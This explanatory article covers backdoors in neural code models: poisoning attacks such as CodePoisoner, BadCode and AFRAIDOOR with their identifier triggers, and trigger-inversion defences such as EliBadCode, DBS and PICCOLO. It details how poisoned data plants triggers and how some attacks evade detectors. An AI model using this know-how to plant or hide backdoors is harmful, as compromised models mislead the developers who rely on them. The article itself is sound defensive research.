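# Recovering and Removing Backdoor Triggers in Neural Code Models by Searching Identifiers and Code Tokens

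## Backdoored code models and the idea of recovering the trigger

A neural code model is a neural network trained on source code. Programmers use such models to find defects, search large collections of programs, summarise or repair functions, and write new code. Like other neural networks, a code model can carry a backdoor, which is a hidden link, learned in training, between a pattern in the input (the trigger) and an output chosen by an attacker. A backdoored model behaves much like a clean one on ordinary programs, but it gives the attacker's output when a program contains the trigger. The trigger is often just an odd name for a function or variable.

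Trigger inversion is a defence applied to a model that has already been trained. The defender searches the model's vocabulary for a name that has the same effect as the attacker's secret one, then trains the model further until that name has no special effect. The main method of this kind for code is EliBadCode, which Sun, Chen and colleagues described in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024), published at the software engineering conference FSE in 2025. To their knowledge, it was then the only technique made specifically for removing backdoors from code models.

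### Three tasks, and how a model receives a name

EliBadCode's developers tested it mainly on three tasks. In defect detection, the model classifies a function as defective or non-defective. The usual data are C functions from two open-source projects, and the task is hard. CodeBERT, a widely used code model, classifies only 62.41% of the test functions correctly. In clone detection, the model decides whether two pieces of code are the same or similar, which helps people remove duplicated code and find plagiarism. In code search, a developer types a query in ordinary English, the model turns the query and every candidate snippet into vectors, and the search engine ranks the snippets by how close their vectors are to the query's.

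In all three tasks, a fixed program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the network runs. Each token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary, which has 50,265 entries in CodeBERT. Common words tend to be single tokens, but identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, functions and methods, are usually split into several.

The most common trigger in this literature is `testo_init`. Sun and colleagues do not show how it splits into tokens, but they count five tokens in `testo_initRet`, seven in `testo_init_retVal` and ten in `testo_init_retVal_getFrame`. The simplest split that fits all three counts is `test`, `o`, `_`, `init`, which would make `testo_init` four tokens long. To recover a trigger name, a defender therefore has to find a short sequence of tokens, in order, without knowing its length.

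### How poisoned training data plant a backdoor

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*. A function opens a network connection with SSLv2, an old, insecure protocol, and a defect detector correctly flags it. The attacker adds one line, `int ret_val_ = 1726`, which doesn't affect the connection. A poisoned detector now classifies the function as non-defective, although it is just as insecure as before.

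To produce this behaviour the attacker needs only a small part of the training data. Li and colleagues assume less than 3%. The attacker inserts the trigger into some samples, changes their labels to the target label (here "non-defective") and mixes them with the rest. The developers then train in the ordinary way, and without knowing it they minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^*) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim X}\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(s),y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(s^*,y^*)\sim X^*}\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(s^*),y^*)$$

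Here $f_{\theta^*}$ is the model with parameters $\theta^*$, $X$ is the set of clean samples (code $s$ with its correct label $y$), and $X^*$ is the set of triggered samples (code $s^*$ with the target label $y^*$). The cross-entropy loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

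The first part of the loss trains the model to do well on ordinary code, and the second trains it to output the target label whenever the trigger is present. Nothing else in the triggered samples justifies that label, so the easiest way for training to reduce the second part is to link the trigger to the label. This link forms most readily when the trigger is rare in normal code, because the trigger then almost always appears with the target label. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) call this a shortcut in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*. A rare trigger also helps the attacker because ordinary users will hardly ever set off the backdoor by accident, and Li and colleagues build this into their design.

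Because of the first part of the loss, testing a model on clean data reveals very little about whether it has a backdoor. In the EliBadCode experiments, CodeBERT scored 62.41% on defect detection without a backdoor and 63.07% with one. CodeT5, another code model, scored 64.17% without a backdoor and 64.06% with one.

A backdoor can reach a user in several ways. Developers collect code from public repositories, where an attacker can publish poisoned repositories and inflate their popularity. A user may also download a finished model, or pay an outside party to train one, and either model may contain a backdoor. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (ICSE 2026) studies a third route, in which the backdoor sits in a pre-trained encoder, the general-purpose part of a model that users adapt to their own task. The adapted model inherits the backdoor even though the user's own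 data are clean. The attack success rate averaged 91.62% over three models and three tasks.

### Renamed identifiers and dead code

Attackers of text classifiers can insert a nonsense word anywhere in a sentence, but doing the same in source code can stop the program from compiling. When Li and colleagues inserted the string "cf" at random positions in programs, as an older attack on text does, none of the samples compiled, while all the samples from their own code-specific strategies did. Triggers for code therefore usually leave a program valid and its behaviour unchanged. Ye and colleagues sort the known triggers into two broad kinds.

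One kind of trigger changes identifiers, either by replacing a name (`getValue` becomes `ret_var_`) or by adding to it (`a` becomes `a_rb`). Another inserts dead code, such as an unused variable or a branch whose condition can never hold. A dead-code trigger may be one fixed statement, or it may vary from sample to sample according to a small grammar. Ye and colleagues study triggers based on coding style, such as a `while` loop where most people would write `for`.

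Dead-code triggers are easier to spot than identifier triggers. In a study with six computer science undergraduates, those who had learned about backdoors in text found dead-code triggers with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and name pieces appended to identifiers with a score of 0.43 to 0.46. Static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, also finds unreachable branches. Sun and colleagues give this as their reason for focusing on identifier triggers. Ye and colleagues point out that developers can neutralise those too by renaming all identifiers in a dataset to a uniform scheme, but they need the training data to do so.

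### CodePoisoner, BadCode and AFRAIDOOR

Sun and colleagues tested their defence against three published attacks, all of which put their triggers in identifier names. They ran each attack on three model architectures (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) and three tasks, poisoning 2% of the training data, which produced 27 backdoored models.

CodePoisoner, an attack by Li and colleagues, offers several strategies, including dead code. The EliBadCode tests use the simplest one, which changes the function's name to `testo_init` in every poisoned sample. In the original paper's clone-detection example, the poisoned model correctly classifies two file-copying methods as clones, but its answer changes to "non-clone" when the second method is renamed `testo_init`. Someone who had copied protected code could use this to get it past a checker. Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.3%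 across defect detection, clone detection and code repair.

BadCode comes from *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and several of the same people built the defence. The attack appends a short token to an existing identifier; the EliBadCode tests use `rb`. The attacker picks a target word that is common in queries, such as "file", and the model learns to rank code with the token highly when a query contains that word. The effect requires both the word in the query and the token in the code. In the paper's example, a developer asks for code that returns "whether the given URI is valid". The clean model ranks a snippet with a known denial-of-service weakness thirteenth. When one variable is changed from `IPv6address` to `IPv6address_sh`, the backdoored model ranks the snippet first. The original experiments covered only code search, and the EliBadCode group adapted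 the attack to defect and clone detection.

The third attack, AFRAIDOOR, was introduced in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Its trigger has no fixed name. The attackers train a small model of their own and compute its gradients, which measure how its error would change if a given token in the input changed. They use these gradients to choose a new name for each variable in a program that pushes the small model towards the target output. Programs differ in their variables and in where those occur, so each program receives different names. For example, if the target output has to do with loading data, a variable called `path` may become `data`. Such renamings are adversarial perturbations, changes to an input that mislead a model even when nobody has planted a backdoor in it. The attack turns them into a backdoor by using them as training material.

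This makes the poisoned samples hard to pick out. Yang and colleagues applied spectral signature, a method that ranks training samples by how much their internal representations differ from the rest, to poisoned code-summarisation data. It found on average 1.42% of the AFRAIDOOR samples, against 94.71% of samples with a fixed dead-code trigger. Three human participants found 4.45% of the AFRAIDOOR samples, a rough figure given how few people took part. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) criticises AFRAIDOOR for choosing each name separately, which may lead to a poor combination, and for producing names that work less well on data unlike those they came from. Yang and colleagues developed AFRAIDOOR for code summarisation and method-name prediction, so its use on the three EliBadCode tasks is again an adaptation.

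### Two measures of a backdoor

The standard measure for classification tasks is the attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of samples that the model gives the target label once the trigger is inserted, counting only samples that don't get that label without the trigger. Defenders want a low ASR. Suppose a backdoored defect detector has "non-defective" as its target label, and a test set holds 1,000 defective functions. Without the trigger, the detector classifies 600 as defective and misses 400. If it classifies 594 of those 600 as non-defective after the trigger is inserted, the ASR is 594/600, or 99%.

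Li and colleagues use this definition, counting only samples that the poisoned model places outside the target class before the trigger is added. Sun and colleagues say they follow it, but their formula refers to "non-target label samples", which could also mean all 1,000. The choice matters because these detectors are weak. A clean detector whose output the trigger did not change would have an ASR of 0% on the first count and 40% on the second, because it already misses 400 of the 1,000 functions.

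In the EliBadCode experiments, CodePoisoner and BadCode reached an ASR of at least 98.48% on every model and both classification tasks before any defence was applied. AFRAIDOOR's ASR was between 93.12% and 96.43%.

Code search has no labels, so researchers use the average normalised rank (ANR), which is the position of the triggered snippet in the result list divided by the length of the list, averaged over queries. If the list has 200 entries and the triggered snippet comes 10th, 20th and 30th for three queries, the normalised ranks are 5%, 10% and 15%, and the ANR is 10%. Attackers want a low ANR, which means the snippet ranks near the top, and defenders want a high one.

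Interpreting an ANR requires knowing where the snippets ranked before the attack, and the papers are imprecise about this. *You See What I Want You to See* (Wan et al., 2022), which introduced the measure, reports that its attack raises a snippet "from top 50% to top 4.43%". The BadCode paper (Sun et al.) says in one place that the snippets originally ranked at 50% and in another that they came from the top 50%, and the EliBadCode paper also contains both versions. These are different experiments, because snippets that all start at the midpoint of the list have an initial ANR of 50%, while snippets spread evenly over the top half have one of about 25%.

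The BadCode results show fairly clearly that, at least in that paper, the starting point was near the middle of the list. Clean models there have an average ANR of 47.36%, and in a separate comparison of triggers some clean values exceed 50%, with a maximum of 54.14%. The average could not exceed 50% if the snippets came only from the top half.

The EliBadCode paper reports an ANR of 9.11% to 11.01% for its backdoored models and about 25% for its repaired models, but gives no figure for clean models. If the snippets started in the middle of the ranking, as seems likely, the repair undid well under half of the attacker's gain. If they started throughout the top half, 25% would mean a complete repair. Sun and colleagues take the first view, conceding that the method does not return the snippets to the 50% position.

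### What the defender has to work with

EliBadCode is meant for a defender who already holds a suspect model, for instance one from a public platform. The defender has full access to the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. The method does not apply directly when the defender can see only the model's outputs. The defender also has some clean samples, meaning correctly labelled programs without the trigger. The trigger search used 30 samples per class in the classification tasks, while the later retraining used a tenth of the training data. The defender does not know the trigger or the target label, or, in code search, the target word. Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker, wishing to stay hidden, will not put several backdoors into one model and will leave most labels clean. With only two labels, this means one is infected and one is clean.

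Several detection methods look for the trigger directly, but they need a sample that contains it. Spectral signature searches the poisoned training set. ONION, which researchers adapted from text to code, removes words from an input when the text becomes more fluent without them, so it can only catch a trigger that is in the input. The defender in this setting has neither a poisoned training set nor a triggered input. The training set stayed with whoever trained the model or, in the case of a poisoned encoder, the user's own training set never contained the trigger. The defender's clean samples don't contain the trigger either, and the first part of the training loss has made the model behave normally on them, so the first triggered program the defender receives may well be the attack itself.

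Trying every name is also infeasible, since there are about 6.4 × 10^18 possible sequences of just four CodeBERT tokens. The remaining place to look is the model, whose weights must encode the link between the trigger and the attacker's target output if the backdoor works.

EliBadCode uses the clean samples in three stages. First, for each possible target label, the defender searches for a short token sequence, the inverted trigger, that pushes the model toward that label on the clean samples when it replaces an identifier. Second, the defender checks whether one label is much easier to reach than the others, as it should be in a backdoored model. If none stands out, the model counts as clean. Third, the defender removes the backdoor through unlearning, which means inserting the inverted trigger into some of the clean samples, keeping their correct labels, and training the model a little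 further so that the sequence no longer leads to the target label. The inverted trigger need not match the attacker's trigger exactly, as long as the model responds to both in the same way.

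## Why searching for a code trigger is harder than searching for an image trigger

Defenders of code models took the idea of trigger inversion from work on image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that has learned to answer "4" whenever a small white square appears in the bottom right corner. Making the model read every digit as a 4 would normally require changing many pixels, but the backdoor reduces this to the pixels that the square covers. A defender can therefore find the backdoor by measuring, for each label, the smallest change that makes the model give every image that label. A label that needs far less change than the others is probably the attacker's target.

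### The search on images

Wang and colleagues describe a trigger with two arrays of numbers. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers the original image $x$:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label $y$, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

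$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell(f(x'),y) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is the mean cross-entropy loss over a set of clean images, with $y$ as the target label. It is low when the trigger makes the model classify nearly all of them as $y$. The second term penalizes the total size of the mask, with weight $\lambda$.

Gradient descent works well for image triggers because pixel values can change in small steps. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the pattern has brightness 1.0 at that point, a mask value of 0.50 gives 0.600 and a mask value of 0.51 gives 0.608. Both are ordinary shades of grey, the model's output changes only slightly between them, and the gradient shows whether to raise or lower the mask value. The mask also means the defender does not have to guess where the trigger is or how large it is. The penalty shrinks every part of the mask that does not help to produce the target label, so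 a search that starts with a large trigger can end with a small one. The result may be smaller than the attacker's trigger or look a little different, because the search keeps only what is needed to produce that label.

### The same search with tokens

For code, the defender looks for a sequence of tokens $t = (t_1,\dots,t_m)$. For each label $y$, the sequence should minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{inv}(t,y) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim X'}\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(s\oplus t),\,y)$$

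where $X'$ is the small set of clean samples and $s \oplus t$ is the program $s$ with the sequence inserted. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, wrote this objective for models that process ordinary text, and Sun and colleagues carried it over to code.

Unlike the image objective, this one has no size penalty. Wang and colleagues compare the sizes of triggers that all work, whereas defenders of token models fix the trigger length and compare losses to see how well each trigger works.

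Even the first term is hard to minimise, because a token enters the network as a row number. In BERT, a widely used text model, the word "way" is number 2126, and the network looks up row 2126 in a table to get a vector of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding. Row numbers are arbitrary, so token 2127 may have nothing to do with "way". The gradient also cannot pass back through the lookup. The defender can get a gradient for the token by writing it as a vector with a 1 in position 2126 and zeros elsewhere, then multiplying that vector by the table, which gives the same embedding. But this gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, say to 99% "way" and 1% some other token, and no program can contain that mixture. The defender has to swap the whole token, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of doing so.

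Another option is to optimise the embedding directly and then look for the nearest real token. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which presents a backdoor scanner for text models, shows how this fails. It tests a sentiment classifier with the trigger word "immensity" from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. An optimised embedding flipped the classifier's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only 25% of them.

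Shen and colleagues attribute such failures to the model's training. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, whose embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. Training shapes the model's behaviour at those points but leaves it largely undefined elsewhere, so an optimiser that can move anywhere in the space finds places where the loss is low for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Odd images can also lie far from the training data, but an attacker can still show one to the model, whereas an embedding that matches no token cannot be written into a program.

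Triggers that span several tokens are also harder to search for. The trigger "Immensity", for example, consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues ran GBDA, an existing gradient method for fooling text models, with three adjacent positions to fill, and all three converged on the same candidates, "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of the top ten candidates from each position had an attack success rate above 70%, while the true trigger had 100%. GBDA optimised each position separately, and nothing made the three pieces form one word.

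### Why the length has to be fixed in advance

A name can have four tokens or five, and gradient descent can't move from one length to the other. Starting with a long sequence and cutting it down doesn't help, because a long enough sequence can change the model's output without any backdoor. Liu and colleagues point out that in sentiment analysis, an optimiser easily finds a string of words that pushes every review to one class, even in a clean model. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) minimised the same loss on code models trained on clean data and found that natural triggers, patterns that act like backdoor triggers although nobody planted them, were widespread.

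Defenders therefore fix the trigger length in advance. Shen and colleagues use ten tokens, and Sun and colleagues use five, which they say covers over 90% of identifiers. If the chosen length is longer than the real trigger, the search fills the extra positions with tokens unrelated to the backdoor, which EliBadCode removes in an extra step called trigger anchoring.

Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the guessed trigger length is too short by planting longer triggers and running EliBadCode with its usual five tokens. The table shows the results after the repair. A low ASR and a high ANR are good for the defender.

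| True trigger | Tokens | ASR, defect detection | ASR, clone detection | ANR, code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `testo_initRet` | 5 | 0.24% | 6.34% | 25.52% |
| `testo_init_retVal` | 7 | 2.07% | 7.57% | 24.35% |
| `testo_init_retVal_getFrame` | 10 | 4.84% | 9.16% | 22.47% |

The defence gets slightly worse as the trigger grows. Sun and colleagues explain that the search recovers the effective part of the trigger, which is enough for the repair. That is plausible for these triggers, which all begin with `testo_init` and were planted by ordinary poisoning. But an attacker can also train a model to ignore partial triggers. The SOS attack on text models does this by adding correctly labelled training samples that contain only pieces of the trigger. Shen and colleagues distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 87.5% accuracy under SOS, compared with 95% and 100% under two other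 advanced attacks. The length tests on code don't include this kind of trigger, which would be a much harder case for a five-token search.

Sun and colleagues also argue that ten-token identifiers are very rare and that developers would notice them in the data. Developers are less able to notice them when the attacker trained the model and kept the data.

PICCOLO instead handles unknown length by not requiring the whole trigger. One of its test models had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair of words from it was enough to flip the model reliably. Liu and colleagues therefore test whether the model is unusually sensitive to a likely trigger word. They train a linear classifier to tell, from the model's internal summary of a sentence, whether the word is in it. Then they measure which parts of that summary matter most to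 the model's final decision. If these closely match the parts the classifier uses, the model has probably learned to treat the word as a signal. For this model, the alignment score for "belief" was 193, above the threshold of 170. A clean model scored at most 119 on its own most suspicious word. Without this test, PICCOLO's accuracy on one set of models fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

A test like this can show that a model has a backdoor, but it doesn't produce the working trigger that EliBadCode needs for unlearning.

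### Searching through mixtures of tokens

PICCOLO and DBS (dynamic bound-scaling), the method of Shen and colleagues, both rely on relaxation. The defender replaces the choice of one token with a weighted mixture of many, optimises the weights by gradient descent, and tries to end with all the weight on one token.

PICCOLO mixes whole words. Each unknown word is a list of probabilities $x$ over a dictionary of about 7,000 common words, and two matrix multiplications turn it into embeddings:

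$$e = x \times M_{w2t} \times M_{t2e}$$

The first matrix maps words to their tokens, and the second maps tokens to embeddings. The three tokens of "immensity" belong to one dictionary entry, so their weights change together and the search recovers the right word. When Liu and colleagues mixed separate tokens instead, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 81.9%.

This solution is hard to transfer to code because programmers make up names freely, and no dictionary of common words contains `testo_init`. Liu and colleagues tested a similar case by choosing trigger words from outside PICCOLO's dictionary. The scanner then detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models, and the rate returned to 83% or more when they enlarged the dictionary to include the triggers. A code defender could not build a complete dictionary, since the number of possible names is practically unlimited.

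DBS mixes tokens, so it needs no dictionary beyond the model's own vocabulary. Each of the $m$ trigger positions holds a mixture of the embeddings of all $p$ tokens:

$$\tilde e_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_{ij}\,e(c_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{p}\exp(w_{ik}/\tau)}$$

Here $c_j$ is the $j$-th token in the vocabulary, $e(c_j)$ is its embedding, and $w_{ij}$ is a weight that gradient descent can change. The formula on the right, a softmax, makes the shares $\alpha_{ij}$ positive and ensures they add up to 1. The mixture therefore always lies in the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

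The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the mixture is spread across tokens. If a vocabulary has three tokens with weights 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 51%, 31% and 19% at $\tau = 2$. At $\tau = 0.25$ the shares are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, so the mixture is almost a single token.

Neither a high nor a low temperature works well alone. At a high temperature, the loss changes smoothly with the weights, but the search tends to stop at blends that have a low loss and match no real token. At a low temperature, the search gives nearly pure tokens, but the loss has many separate peaks and valleys, and the optimiser gets stuck on a real token that barely affects the model.

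Shen and colleagues solve this by starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually. They reason that the true trigger has a low loss at every temperature, because it puts all the weight on one token in each position. As the temperature falls, the region of low loss around the true trigger shrinks but still contains it. An optimiser that starts each stage inside that region should end up at the trigger.

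At regular intervals the algorithm compares the current loss with a fixed bound. If the loss is below the bound, the algorithm halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the weights so the search resumes from a different point. For example, the temperature might fall from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, then rise to 1.25 because the loss is no longer below the bound. The algorithm saves a trigger only if every position has settled on one token and the loss is below the bound.

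This backtracking depends on the defender knowing roughly how small the loss of the best solution should be. A trigger that works reliably must have a very small loss, so any solution with a larger loss can be rejected. In most optimisation problems, there is no way to tell a merely good solution from the best one. An attacker can try to defeat this check by training the model so that the triggered loss stays higher. In tests by Shen and colleagues, this reduced detection to between 55% and 65% in the most extreme setting, but the attack's success rate also fell to between 43% and 53%.

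On more than 1,500 TrojAI text models, DBS detected backdoors with 90.5% to 97.5% accuracy. In a smaller test with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each task, removing the falling temperature lowered accuracy to about 60%, mostly because the method flagged clean models as backdoored. Removing backtracking caused it to miss more backdoored models.

### What happens to DBS on code

Sun and colleagues adapted DBS to code as one of their baselines. It could run on defect and clone detection but not on code search, because DBS runs one search per target, and in code search the target word could be almost any combination of tokens.

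The paper reports that DBS had "almost no effect" on the backdoored code models, but also that it was the best of the three baselines and performed about as well as another baseline on the BadCode attack. It's therefore unclear how complete the failure was. DBS also wrongly flagged three of the six clean code models in the test as backdoored, a false positive rate of 50%.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the smaller vocabulary. They first remove every token that could not be part of a legal identifier, which for Java leaves 15,838 of CodeBERT's 50,265 tokens, and they give DBS this shorter list too. They say that because DBS optimises inside a convex hull, the smaller vocabulary "leads to more local optima", points where the search gets stuck although better solutions exist. This explanation is reasonable, because a mixture can move from one token towards another through many intermediate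 blends, and removing two-thirds of the tokens leaves fewer paths around a local optimum.

But they don't report a comparison of DBS on the full code vocabulary and on the reduced list, and they don't measure local optima. The remaining 15,838 tokens still far outnumber the 768 dimensions of CodeBERT's embeddings, so it isn't obvious that the mixtures run out of directions to move in. Other causes could produce the same result. For example, defect detectors this weak may be easy to push to either label, which would create many misleading local optima. The evidence that DBS did badly on these models is stronger than the evidence for the reason given.

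### How much of the difficulty comes from code

Searching for an image trigger is easier than searching for a code trigger, even when there are far more possible image triggers, because nearly every small step in the image search gives useful information about the next one. A trigger of nine colour pixels in a fixed place, with 256 levels per channel, has about $10^{65}$ possible versions. Five tokens from the Java list can form about $10^{21}$ sequences, roughly 320 times fewer than with the full vocabulary.

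Most of the obstacles also affect ordinary text. Text models use the same lookup table, text triggers have unknown lengths, and a mixture of two words is not a word, just as a mixture of two tokens is not an identifier. Code adds names that are in no dictionary and rules about which tokens are legal.

Whether the rules help depends on how the defender searches. A relaxation relies on blends between tokens, and if Sun and colleagues are right, a shorter token list makes those blends less useful. A search that moves only between real tokens benefits from having fewer to try. EliBadCode searches this way, and in one test without the filter it failed to recover a useful trigger, leaving the ASR at 100% after the repair. The finite list also means that any result is a sequence of real tokens, so the defender can measure its loss exactly.

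On text, though, the relaxation worked better. Shen and colleagues compared DBS with UAT, an older method that uses the gradient to replace one real token with another. UAT's detection accuracy was between 78.3% and 89.7%, lower than that of DBS on every set of models. However, they ran UAT with only the most promising replacement for each position, while EliBadCode considers 64 per position and measures the actual loss of many candidate triggers before choosing one. EliBadCode's advantage over DBS on code may therefore come as much from its more thorough search as from anything special about programming languages.

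## Limiting the search to legal names and suitable positions

EliBadCode tries out real tokens, so its chance of success depends on how many tokens it has to choose from and where in a program it inserts them. Before the search begins, it cuts the model's vocabulary down to tokens that can appear in an identifier, and it picks the identifier in each clean sample that the candidate trigger will replace.

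### Which tokens can appear in a name

Every programming language has rules for names, and a compiler rejects a program that breaks them. A Java name must begin with a letter, a dollar sign or an underscore, and the rest of the name may also include digits. For example, `testo_init`, `$tmp` and `x2` are legal, while `2x`, `my-var` and `a+b` are not.

These rules tell a defender which tokens to ignore. If a token contains a space, a bracket or an operator such as `+=`, no name can contain it. The Java list that Sun and colleagues made from CodeBERT's vocabulary keeps slightly less than a third of the tokens (15,838 of 50,265). The saving applies at every position of the trigger, so it multiplies. For one token the choice shrinks by a factor of 3.2, for three tokens by 32, and for five tokens by the factor of about 320 given earlier:

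$$\frac{50{,}265^5}{15{,}838^5} \approx \frac{3.2\times10^{23}}{1.0\times10^{21}} \approx 320$$

The shorter list still leaves about $10^{21}$ possible sequences, far too many to test them all. With its standard settings, EliBadCode tests about 64 candidate triggers in each of 100 rounds, or about 6,400 for each target label. It therefore has to use gradients to choose promising candidates, and the filter helps by removing tokens that could never be part of a trigger name.

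The justification for the filter changed between versions of the paper. In August 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* that attackers who want to stay hidden follow a language's naming conventions, because odd names would show up in syntax checks and static analysis. But many conventions are matters of taste, and an attacker can ignore them. The published version makes clear that the filter enforces only the compulsory rules. A name like `TESTO__iNiT9` therefore passes even though it breaks common style guides, as do the arbitrary names that a tool substitutes for meaningful ones in obfuscated code.

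An attacker who wants a working program can't evade the filter by choosing an illegal name, but he could put the trigger somewhere other than a name. A comment or a string can hold almost any character without stopping the program from compiling, and a search over names would miss a trigger there even with the full vocabulary.

Java also has a different rule for the first character of a name, which a single list of tokens can't express. The token `2` is legal at the end of a name but not at the start. If the list includes it, the search may return the illegal name `2testo`, but without it the search can't recover a trigger such as `ret_2`. A separate list for the first position would solve this, but Sun and colleagues don't say how they handled digits.

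They say they wrote different rules for different languages, but they give a vocabulary size only for Java. This matters for reading their results because the defect-detection functions are in C and C++ and the code-search functions are in Python, according to Chen and colleagues, who used the same data in their study of clean models. Python, unlike Java, doesn't allow a dollar sign in a name, so the lists can't be identical, though they should be close in size.

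### What happened without the filter

To see what each part of the method contributes, Sun and colleagues switched the parts off one at a time and repeated the repair. They tested only one model, a CodeBERT defect detector that CodePoisoner had backdoored with `testo_init`. The table also includes the model before repair and a control given the same amount of further training on clean samples with no trigger.

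| Version of the model | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 63.07% | 100% |
| Further training on clean samples only | 63.54% | 98.80% |
| EliBadCode without the token filter | 63.73% | 100% |
| EliBadCode without the choice of position | 62.57% | 0.24% |
| Full EliBadCode | 62.57% | 0.24% |

Without the filter, the repair left the backdoor intact. The repaired model was much like the one that had only clean training, with slightly higher accuracy. This would be expected if the search had returned a sequence unrelated to `testo_init`, because the unlearning step would then have taught the model to ignore a harmless string and left the attacker's trigger working.

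Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger search space. That space may still be searchable, because a single gradient computation scores every token in the vocabulary. Each round therefore takes nearly the same amount of computation with 50,265 tokens as with 15,838. But the search keeps a shortlist of only the 64 best-scoring tokens for each position, and tokens that can't appear in a name may now take those places from the trigger's tokens. In experiments with the full method, the true trigger's tokens dropped off the shortlist when Sun and colleagues made it too short, which shows that this kind of crowding is harmful.

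If crowding is the whole explanation, a larger budget should help. A shortlist of about 200 tokens per position would cover the same share of the full vocabulary as 64 tokens cover of the filtered one. Measuring about 200 candidates per round instead of 64 would then give each possible swap the same chance of being tried as in the filtered search. EliBadCode's search takes about 23 to 53 minutes, depending on the task and model. The unfiltered search would be roughly three times the work, so it might take one to three hours, which is still short compared with training a model.

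A larger search budget would not help if the extra tokens mislead the search. Putting an operator, a bracket or a piece of a comment where a name should be changes how the whole function reads, and this may push a weak defect detector towards "non-defective" without activating the backdoor. A longer search would then find sequences that do this more effectively instead of recovering the trigger.

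A longer unfiltered run would help to separate these explanations, but Sun and colleagues don't report one. They did try the full method with 50, 100 and 150 rounds. With 50 rounds, the search failed on CodeT5 in some scenarios, including CodePoisoner on defect detection. With 100 or 150, it succeeded in all 27 scenarios, so doubling the number of rounds can make a failed search succeed. Searching a whole vocabulary has also worked for UAT, the older method that swaps real tokens, which detected most backdoors in text models with about 30,000 tokens to choose from. The ablation shows that EliBadCode needed the filter in one of the 27 scenarios at its standard number of rounds. It remains unclear whether it would still need the filter with a larger but practical number of rounds.

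### From a legal name to a working program

The filter ensures that a trigger is made of characters that a compiler would accept in a name. The program that contains it may still not compile. Consider this C function, which adds up the numbers in an array:

```c
int sum(int *a, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total += a[i];
    return total;
}
```

The variable `total` appears three times, and all three occurrences have to change together. If only the first becomes `testo_init`, the compiler stops at the fourth line because it can't find a variable called `total`. The new name also can't be a reserved word such as `return`, even though every character in `return` is legal. It can't be `n`, because the function already has a parameter with that name.

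Some clashes are worse because the compiler accepts them. If `total` becomes `i`, the program still compiles, since C allows the loop to have its own variable called `i`. But the loop adds the array's values to its own counter, and the function returns 0 if it finishes.

No token list can rule out these problems, because they depend on the program around the name. For instance, `return` has to stay on the list, since `return_code` is a valid name. A five-token sequence will rarely match a reserved word or an existing name by chance, but the risk is greater after trigger anchoring, which may cut the sequence to one or two tokens.

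A name in a function may also be defined outside it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the clean CodeBERT defect detector correctly flags a C function that lacks checks on critical values. When they replace `device_id`, a field of the `PCIDeviceClass` structure, with `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, the detector changes its answer to non-defective. The new name is legal, but the compiler will reject the function if the structure's definition still uses `device_id`. An attacker would have to change the definition and every other function that uses the field. The example shows that the detector's answer can depend on one name, but Chen and colleagues don't show that anyone could use this to make the detector miss a defect in a working program.

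Another of their examples is easier to carry out. In a Python code-search test, a snippet with a hard-coded secret key ranked sixth for the query "Read credentials from file". Changing the identifier `path` to `filename` moved it to second. Many programmers would choose `filename` anyway, and the word appears in 3.66% of the functions in the Python data.

### How many occurrences the search replaces

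EliBadCode's search also has to put candidate names into programs, but Sun and colleagues do not explain clearly how. They make several copies of each clean sample and replace one identifier in each copy with a placeholder, a special token that stands for unknown text. They write that only one position in each copy changes, and they describe positions as the locations of identifiers. Read literally, this means that only one occurrence of the identifier changes. In the function above, the search would then replace one `total` and leave the other two, and the function would not compile.

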